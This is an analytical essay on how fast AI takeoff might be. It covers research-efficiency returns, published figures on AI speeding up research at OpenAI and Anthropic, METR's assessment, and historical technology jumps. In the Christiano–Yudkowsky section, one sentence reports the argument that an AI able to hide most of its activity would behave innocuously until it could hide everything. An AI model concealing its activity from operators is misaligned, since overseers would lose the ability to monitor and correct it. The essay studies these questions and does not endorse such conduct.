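Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the chance of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. Small choices matter a lot because the central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1. For example, one of the four sources counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and gives a rate of 0.09. Leaving out that source would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. The inputs also come from different periods, all before AI did much of the research.

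The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion. It excludes complete automation of research by AI, and it counts research judgement better than any person's only as a gain in efficiency. TasteVal suggests that AI may already be reaching that level of judgement on some problems. These large omissions bias the model's results in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which matters more.

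The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

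### How fast efficiency is improving

Published rates of software improvement differ by more than a factor of ten. Past studies found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, and that image recognition improved at nearly the same pace. For running models, the best estimate Tadepalli found is a 3.2-fold improvement a year, based on the prices of openly available models that reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science. Raw prices have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but those falls also reflect better chips, competition between sellers, and the training of small models to imitate large ones.

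More recent evidence points towards the higher end. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other researchers combined many models' scores on different tests into one scale of ability, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability fell that fast, Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns would be about 2.1 instead of 1.07. However, the sixfold estimate is for training, and a method that reduces the computing power needed to train a model doesn't always reduce the computing power needed to run it.

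So efficiency may well have improved faster than Tadepalli's central figure. But r may not be higher by the same proportion, because the companies' research effort may also have grown faster than their staff numbers. Much of the recent progress may have depended on more computing power for experiments, and AI has begun to do some of the research. Together, the estimates of r and the newer evidence on efficiency are perhaps 1.3 times as likely if the takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. A study that measured both running costs and research effort inside one company, and found an r of 2 or more after allowing for chips, would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff.

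### The shape of an explosion

Under the growth law, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date whenever r is above 1, even slightly. Nobody expects that to happen, but it affects how people imagine an explosion. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes mostly from the choice of equation.

The law describes self-improvement as continuous, but in reality it happens in rounds that take time, because researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can keep accelerating but can't become infinite by any date, however large each step is.

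Growth can become infinite only if the rounds of improvement shorten towards zero quickly enough for endlessly many of them to fit into a finite time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the whole endless series four years. When rounds shorten this quickly, the improvements can even get smaller, provided that they still add up without limit. Ord concludes that whether growth becomes infinite depends more on the length of the rounds than on the size of each improvement.

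Training a model always takes some time, so Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. At first, efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as software approaches its limits. Only the second phase looks like an explosion with r above 1. The whole process could still be very fast. If automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year.

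Ord's analysis also implies a limit to what anyone could learn from early measurements. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. It seems to be heading for infinity at a finite date, but it could keep growing in this pattern forever without reaching infinity. An r above 1 over some period is evidence that an explosion is under way, though r could fall later. Noise makes early measurements even harder to interpret. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds random variation to the same growth law, partly to examine how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. It recalls a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth started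 to slow within about a decade of their paper.

Generation times may be easier to observe than r, since a company knows when it started and finished work on each model. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report them, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A fall in the time between generations from months to weeks, with each generation still improving on the last by as much as before, would be perhaps three times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one heading for a slow one.

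## How much has AI sped up research inside AI companies?

Most of the data behind the estimates of r date from before AI did much research. AI now does a good deal of it, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much. These figures are hard to compare because they measure four different quantities, which people often confuse:

- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the share of its research work that AI does without close supervision
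- the gain in staff productivity, or how much more people get done with AI than without it
- the gain in the overall pace of progress, or how much faster the company's models improve

Takeoff speed depends on the overall pace, which is also the hardest of these to measure. The others can rise a lot without changing it much. For example, an engineer might spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and half on other work. If AI starts writing 80 per cent of the code, the engineer might write the rest in 4 hours, spend another 4 checking the AI's code, and still need 20 for the other work. The same work would then take 28 hours, making the engineer only about 1.4 times as productive. The AI may also still be doing nothing without close supervision, since the engineer checks all of its code.

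Even when AI works unsupervised, the productivity gain can be limited. By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over work that used to fill a quarter of everyone's time, staff get about 1.3 times as much done. Taking over a quarter of their tasks would help less if those were the quick ones. Even much faster staff need chips for their experiments, and some of the improvement in AI models comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

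### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January, but by mid-August used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. By then, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. This figure counts only running time, so a researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds three agent-workdays even if the agents achieve nothing.

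The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a lot. Agents still needed help with longer jobs, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures.

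One episode suggests that computing power may limit how fast OpenAI's researchers can work. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the following week those models' share of the chips in one group of experiments fell sharply. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

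In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

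A reader of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out a puzzle in the eightfold figure. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, code output can't more than double. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now add a lot of code that takes less thought, or probably both. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one type of error. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so it didn't save the company four years.

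In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sorted the company's research and development into 378 categories of work and found that the share Claude led had risen from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Campbell (2026) reports the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one forecaster extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Five months of data is limited support for that forecast. The remaining categories may also be harder for AI to lead, since agents at OpenAI still do very little of the planning.

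Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A model from November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. But in another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

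### How much faster staff work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on only some of them. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them a fifth. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its measure of AI's usefulness is now mainly of historical interest. But it showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

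METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. If people leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate how much it helps. Randomised trials may therefore become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, although METR thinks shorter, more intensive ones could reduce the problem.

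Even an accurate measure of speed can be a poor measure of AI's benefit. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or the company's leaders). Speed overstates the benefit when people do extra tasks just because AI makes them quick, as with the 800 fixes, and understates it when AI lets people do more valuable work.

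METR had also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging this kind of gain. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### The dispute over the fourfold gain

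When Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure, in its documentation for Mythos Preview, it didn't clearly explain what the figure meant. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On the strongest reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if everyone there did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. That would be worth far more than having four times as many staff, because some steps have to be done one after another and extra staff do little to speed those up. It would also be worth more than doing last week's tasks four times as fast, since some of those tasks were only worth doing because AI made them quick.

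Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain in this strong sense was very unlikely, and guessed the gain was about 1.55x. Believing Anthropic's figure would have moved Greenblatt's median forecast for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

To convert staff speed into overall progress, Greenblatt used a simple model:

pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × s^0.55

Here s is how many times as fast staff work, and a pace of 1 is the rate of progress without AI. The model assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff share the same chips for experiments. Greenblatt was unsure of its value and considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which makes a big difference:

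| Staff speed | Pace if exponent is 0.3 | If 0.55 | If 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 times | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

With the middle exponent, a company whose engineers were all like the one in the earlier example would progress only about 14 per cent faster, even though AI wrote 80 per cent of its code. To double its pace, its staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require staff about eight times as fast. Anthropic had written that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, which implies staff 40 times as fast.

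The disagreement is mostly about how much computing power limits research. In Greenblatt's model, Anthropic's figure of 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, which isn't absurd. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If the exponent equals that share, doubling the pace takes staff who are 16 times as fast. Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic may also have meant that the pace would double when its staff *reported* a 40-fold gain. If people greatly overestimate their gains, the true gain could be much lower than 40-fold.

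### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve avoids these conversions. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, staffing, AI use and training compute, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear way to grade the result, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

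The main published evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's comparison of progress after October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

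Unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could date a model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, even if the public never did. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal models make that explanation much less convincing.

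The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, 1.4 may be closer to the truth, but in the second, 1.9 may be the better guide. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

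A bigger problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind many of them. METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

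Anthropic's own figures were close to the estimate, which is some independent reason to take it seriously. In a document published in August, the company said its research was significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models from July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

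The result also surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that others found the result surprising.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. But it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

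If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that implies staff work about four times as fast. So the figure that Greenblatt found very unlikely in the spring is roughly what METR's central estimate implies for the autumn. The range is wide. With the same 80 per cent share, staff would work 1.7 times as fast if the overall pace were 1.3 times what it was, and about nine times as fast if the pace had tripled.

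Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, arrived at a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra also treats software as only part of AI progress, so software alone would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If chips and staff matter equally in software research, the required staff speed-up is the square of the gain in software, so staff would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up easy improvements sooner, and AI then has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

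Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for her own estimate. This supports the estimate only modestly, because self-reports have been too high before and the estimate itself is very uncertain.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli's reasoning is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research also depends on computing power for experiments, and Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add more of it as AI made its researchers faster. In Greenblatt's model, staff who are four times as fast make software improve 2.1 times as fast on the same chips, but four times as fast if the company also has four times as many chips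 for experiments.

AI may still have caused the acceleration indirectly, by making the extra chips worth buying. But if chips account for half of the recent acceleration, AI would have produced much less of it alone. This matters for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without extra chips. As long as companies can keep buying chips, though, AI and extra computing power can speed up research together.

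### How close this is to a self-sustaining loop

Whether takeoff is fast depends on whether better models keep increasing the pace of research. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, ten years of progress would still take five, which isn't a fast takeoff. If it started at twice the old rate and doubled every six months, the same progress would take about 20 months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research, and others only for growth that AI sustains by itself. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists say they are least certain about how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Acceleration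 could stop because data or computing power runs short, or because the gains are useful only for particular algorithms. They found none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. But they describe their numbers as a very loose first draft, so we can't tell from the paper how close current gains are to the point where acceleration would sustain itself.

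METR also reported no clear bottlenecks at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes this as a finding about the next year, which is a much weaker claim than that no bottleneck will ever appear. Anthropic has already run into one, because people struggled to review all the code as Claude wrote more of it. The company now has Claude check proposed changes too. Anthropic estimates that these automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

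Greenblatt's guess for the spring implies a pace of about 1.2, and METR's estimate for the autumn is about 2, but the difference between them isn't reliable evidence of a trend. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, so the pace may already have been well above 1.2 in the spring. The data also lag because, as METR has pointed out, nobody can measure a gain in capability until a finished model has it. The help that today's models give to research will appear mostly in the scores of later ones.

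METR's result is perhaps 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be fast than if it will be slow. A doubling of the pace at this stage fits Christiano's slow takeoff well, but METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, so the pace may still rise a lot. If a similar assessment in late 2027 found a pace at least four times the baseline without a corresponding increase in research compute, a fast takeoff would look considerably more likely. If the models were much better but the pace was still about twice the baseline, I would expect even people who now lean towards a fast takeoff to reconsider.

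### What companies should report

Companies mostly publish what is easy to count, such as code and agent running time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends also reporting how staff spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. Companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials. METR's work at Anthropic was similar, and its redactions show the main drawback of this arrangement, that everyone else has to trust the auditor.

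Greenblatt suggests better surveys, preferably run by outsiders. Companies should publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and focus on staff who have thought carefully about what a productivity gain means. The average answer from a large group matters less, because most people won't have considered the difference between working four times as fast and finishing certain tasks four times as fast.

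Anthropic proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. But Bot Mutiny notes that during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Knowing the allocation at one point in time also wouldn't settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. To settle it, Anthropic would need to publish how fast its research compute grew before and after October 2025, which it could do without revealing how many chips it has.

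## Would one new method produce a sudden jump?

Anthropic's models have improved faster because people and AI systems are getting better at refining one kind of AI. A takeoff could also start with the discovery of a new method. If general ability depends on a few simple methods and researchers have found all but one, whoever finds the last one might get far ahead of everyone else almost at once.

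Hanson admitted that this was hard to disprove, but in his reply about AlphaGo Zero he relied on the opposite view, that broad ability needs many simple tools combined in complicated ways. He argued that most of the difficulty in software lies in managing the combination. If general ability works the same way, there is no last tool to find, and a team with an excellent new one would still have most of the work ahead.

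A participant in the 2017 discussion answered, much as Yudkowsky does, that evolution never gave people separate mental tools for physics or programming, so an AI might also acquire such abilities together. Someone else pointed out that the saws and drills in a toolbox can make a wardrobe and many other things, though none of them is specifically for making wardrobes, so being able to do many jobs doesn't show that a system has only one tool.

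### Three more tests from 2017

Besides the commenter's four findings, the discussion produced three tests of this disagreement. A scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform would be evidence for a sudden jump, and so would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. If researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own weights and design, and performance barely improved, that would be evidence against a jump.

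Neuroscientists have reached no such consensus. The strongest evidence for uniformity comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has a similar layered structure almost throughout. Its regions can also take on unfamiliar work. When Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, the animals could use it to respond to light. But other parts of the brain are much more varied. When Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells into more than 3,000 groups in 2023, they found a great deal of variety in the midbrain and hindbrain. Nobody knows what the cortex's repeated circuit computes, so even a uniform cortex might not work in a simple way.

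AI has come closer to passing the complexity test. Programmers once wrote separate systems for grammar, translation and summarising. Language models and coding agents now mostly use one general design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. One AI researcher thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model.

The rest of the system is complex, though. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, although it relies more on its author's experience than on detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as part of software progress. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, estimates in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on commissioned data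 and environments for models to practise in. So Hanson seems to have been wrong that people would have to combine many tools by hand, but right that broad ability needs a huge amount of detail, most of which now comes from training.

The transformer didn't give its discoverers a lasting lead either. Google researchers published it in 2017, OpenAI had the first great commercial success with it five years later, and several companies now have models of similar ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older design grows with computing power, so it became decisive only as companies built larger models. A few big ideas produced most of the progress, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but their benefits arrived over years.

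An idea comparable to the transformer would probably produce results faster today. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies already have the chips.

The test about self-modifying networks is slight evidence against a sudden jump. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used 800 chips to train a network that designed other networks, and many researchers took up the idea. Three years later Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a careful random search did about as well as leading methods of this kind. But AI now improves AI in another way, by writing code and running experiments for the next model. METR thinks this work has caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The test was too narrow to show much about self-improvement in general.

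### Does a weaker version come first?

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build it, somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. By the time the extremely intelligent AI arrived, the transformation would be well under way.

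In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that a technology will always have some precursor, but one with 95 per cent of the technology may not have even 10 per cent of the impact. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which contained little that was new to AI but still broke the trend in computer Go. He also said that nobody had built an aeroplane like the Wright brothers' that flew 80 per cent slower, and that he could think of no earlier company with most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

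He also argued that small gains in ability can cause large changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its activity from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Useful abilities, such as faster vaccine design, may also have little effect until other obstacles disappear.

His example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, shows how this can happen. In a reactor each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each one leads to k new ones on average, and k is below 1, a single starting neutron produces a chain with a total of

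1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, and then the chain dies out. Above k = 1 the reaction grows until something stops it. An hour before it worked, the Chicago reactor was very nearly the same machine but couldn't sustain a reaction at all. So a smooth change in one quantity can produce a sudden change in what a machine can do.

But Fermi's team wasn't surprised, because they counted neutrons as they added each layer of material and predicted quite accurately when the reaction would sustain itself. If AI has a similar threshold, someone measuring the right quantity might be able to predict it, even if the economy showed no sign of it. One such quantity could be r, the returns to research effort, though it is much harder to measure than k was.

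Christiano's argument is strongest where many people compete to make something valuable, because they are unlikely to leave a large improvement unused for long. Few people were working on powered flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, and there was little money in it. AI now attracts enormous investment, and since 2021 it has followed Christiano's pattern fairly closely. For example, useful coding agents that needed constant help came before good ones. Yudkowsky had allowed for progress like this from language models, which he thought learned relatively shallow patterns. He thought somebody might still find a deeper method before the shallow ones had transformed the economy.

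### Jumps in the history of technology

One way to judge how likely such a jump is would be to count how often other technologies have jumped. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconductors. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

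size of jump = (new value − old value) ÷ usual progress per year − years since the old value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

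AI Impacts found 88 moderate or large discontinuities, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those were caused by just ten events. The best-known is the invention of nuclear weapons. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Other events include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and an Egyptian pyramid.

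The base rate depends on how one counts:

| Measure | Large, robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Average share of a trend's total progress | 14% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |

The last row implies about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a given trend over ten years. The 14 per cent is more relevant to whether the stretch of progress from human-level AI to far beyond it will happen in one jump. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps.

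The researcher Nuño Sempere tried to choose technologies without regard to whether they had jumps, and found jumps in 24 per cent of them. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent before allowing for mistakes in the reasoning. He knew of nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and a jump at about human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

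How often jumps occur also depends on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 discontinuities of all sizes per trend for particular features of products, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend for the others. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile, but it did little for Germany's war effort. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are less common in whatever people most want to improve.

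Several of the jumps came from thresholds, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but didn't have the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, so the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. AI might cross such a threshold if it improved steadily at every part of a job but could replace a person only once it could do all of them.

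Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered only two years.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it harder for a jump in a fast-moving field to qualify as a discontinuity. A ten-year jump in building heights may be only a few metres, while one at AI's recent pace would be enormous. A model that was three years ahead of trend wouldn't count as even a moderate discontinuity, yet it could change the world within months. The study is therefore useful evidence that very large jumps are uncommon, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones that could still produce a fast takeoff.

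New methods may also change the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductivity, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A new method has probably sped up AI progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

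### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new method much more radical than reasoning models. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as working things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from an AI that learns more as the human brain does, using a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't yet found. Once a version of this AI does anything impressive, he expects that making it superintelligent will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and no more than two calendar years.

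He argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but gives them no easy way to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work out most things for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. He thinks developers would have to solve nearly all the hard problems before such an AI could do anything important that language models can't, and the same solutions would take it well past human level. Developers could then run it faster, make it larger and copy it.

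Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, because he thinks the brain's computations need no more than that. If so, small teams could develop the method without large investments or income from early products, and superintelligence might arrive in a world much like today's. This would be a fast takeoff even if AI did none of the research.

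*AI 2027* also describes a takeoff that lasts months, but gets there with far more research. In one month, the scenario's 330,000 AI researchers, at 57 times human speed, get through

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

At that rate, they would do the 30 person-years of work in Byrnes's upper figure in about 50 seconds. That many researchers would duplicate a lot of work, but even with λ = 1/2, a team of 100 would need about 27,000 person-years to match what they do in the month, or 900 times Byrnes's figure.

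But the two figures measure different things. Byrnes starts counting only when the new kind of AI becomes impressive, and leaves out the decades of obscure work before then. The research in *AI 2027* improves a descendant of language models through a vast number of experiments that each bring a small gain. One of the scenario's authors replied to Byrnes that getting from the first importantly useful AI to superintelligence would probably take at least thousands of person-years. This author placed a takeoff as fast as the one Byrnes described at roughly the 95th percentile for speed.

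### Could early versions work badly?

The main reply to Byrnes extends Christiano's argument to the new method. Suppose the finished version needs one gaming chip. A version 10,000 times less efficient would need 10,000 chips, which a leading company already has. That company could train a human-level system long before anyone could do it on one chip, and use it to automate much of AI research. If the method's efficiency then improved sixfold a year, as Ho and other researchers estimate for language models, getting from 10,000 chips to one would take about five years.

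Byrnes rejects that rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that to the extent that language models have advanced through a long series of improvements, this is because they use so much data and computing power. A brain-like AI would need much less of both. He also expects existing research on the brain to supply the remaining details quickly once somebody understands the outline.

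But running an incomplete version on 10,000 extra chips helps only if that version already works, even if badly. One of Byrnes's critics argued that incomplete versions should work to some extent, because evolution built the brain in small steps and each step had to be useful. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, an AI with ten of them might be expensive or no cleverer than an average person, and finding the other ten could take years. Someone else answered that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece, even though earlier inventors improved the engine gradually.

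This objection weakens the argument from evolution, but researchers copying the brain would also have working language models. They could attach a new learning method to a language model and benefit from the method before it was good enough to work alone. Byrnes doubts this would help, because he thinks imitation would interfere with real understanding. But people learn a great deal from each other, and AlphaGo started from human games and became stronger than any human player. I think a useful combination of imitation and the new method is more likely than not.

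A simple idea can also take years to develop. The core of a language model may fit in 30 pages, but researchers took a long time to find out which version worked and how to train it. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a new method would start roughly where language models stopped and improve at about the same rate. The prediction about the rate is hard to justify, because new methods often changed the rate of progress in Grace's examples.

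Language models have also become more powerful than Byrnes would have guessed, as he said in early 2026, when he stopped predicting that they would "plateau". In *Foom & Doom 1* he had expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer" for researchers. That looks wrong after this autumn's proofs and METR's finding at Anthropic. His narrower claim, that they can't go on creating new concepts and building on them for years without people, is still open.

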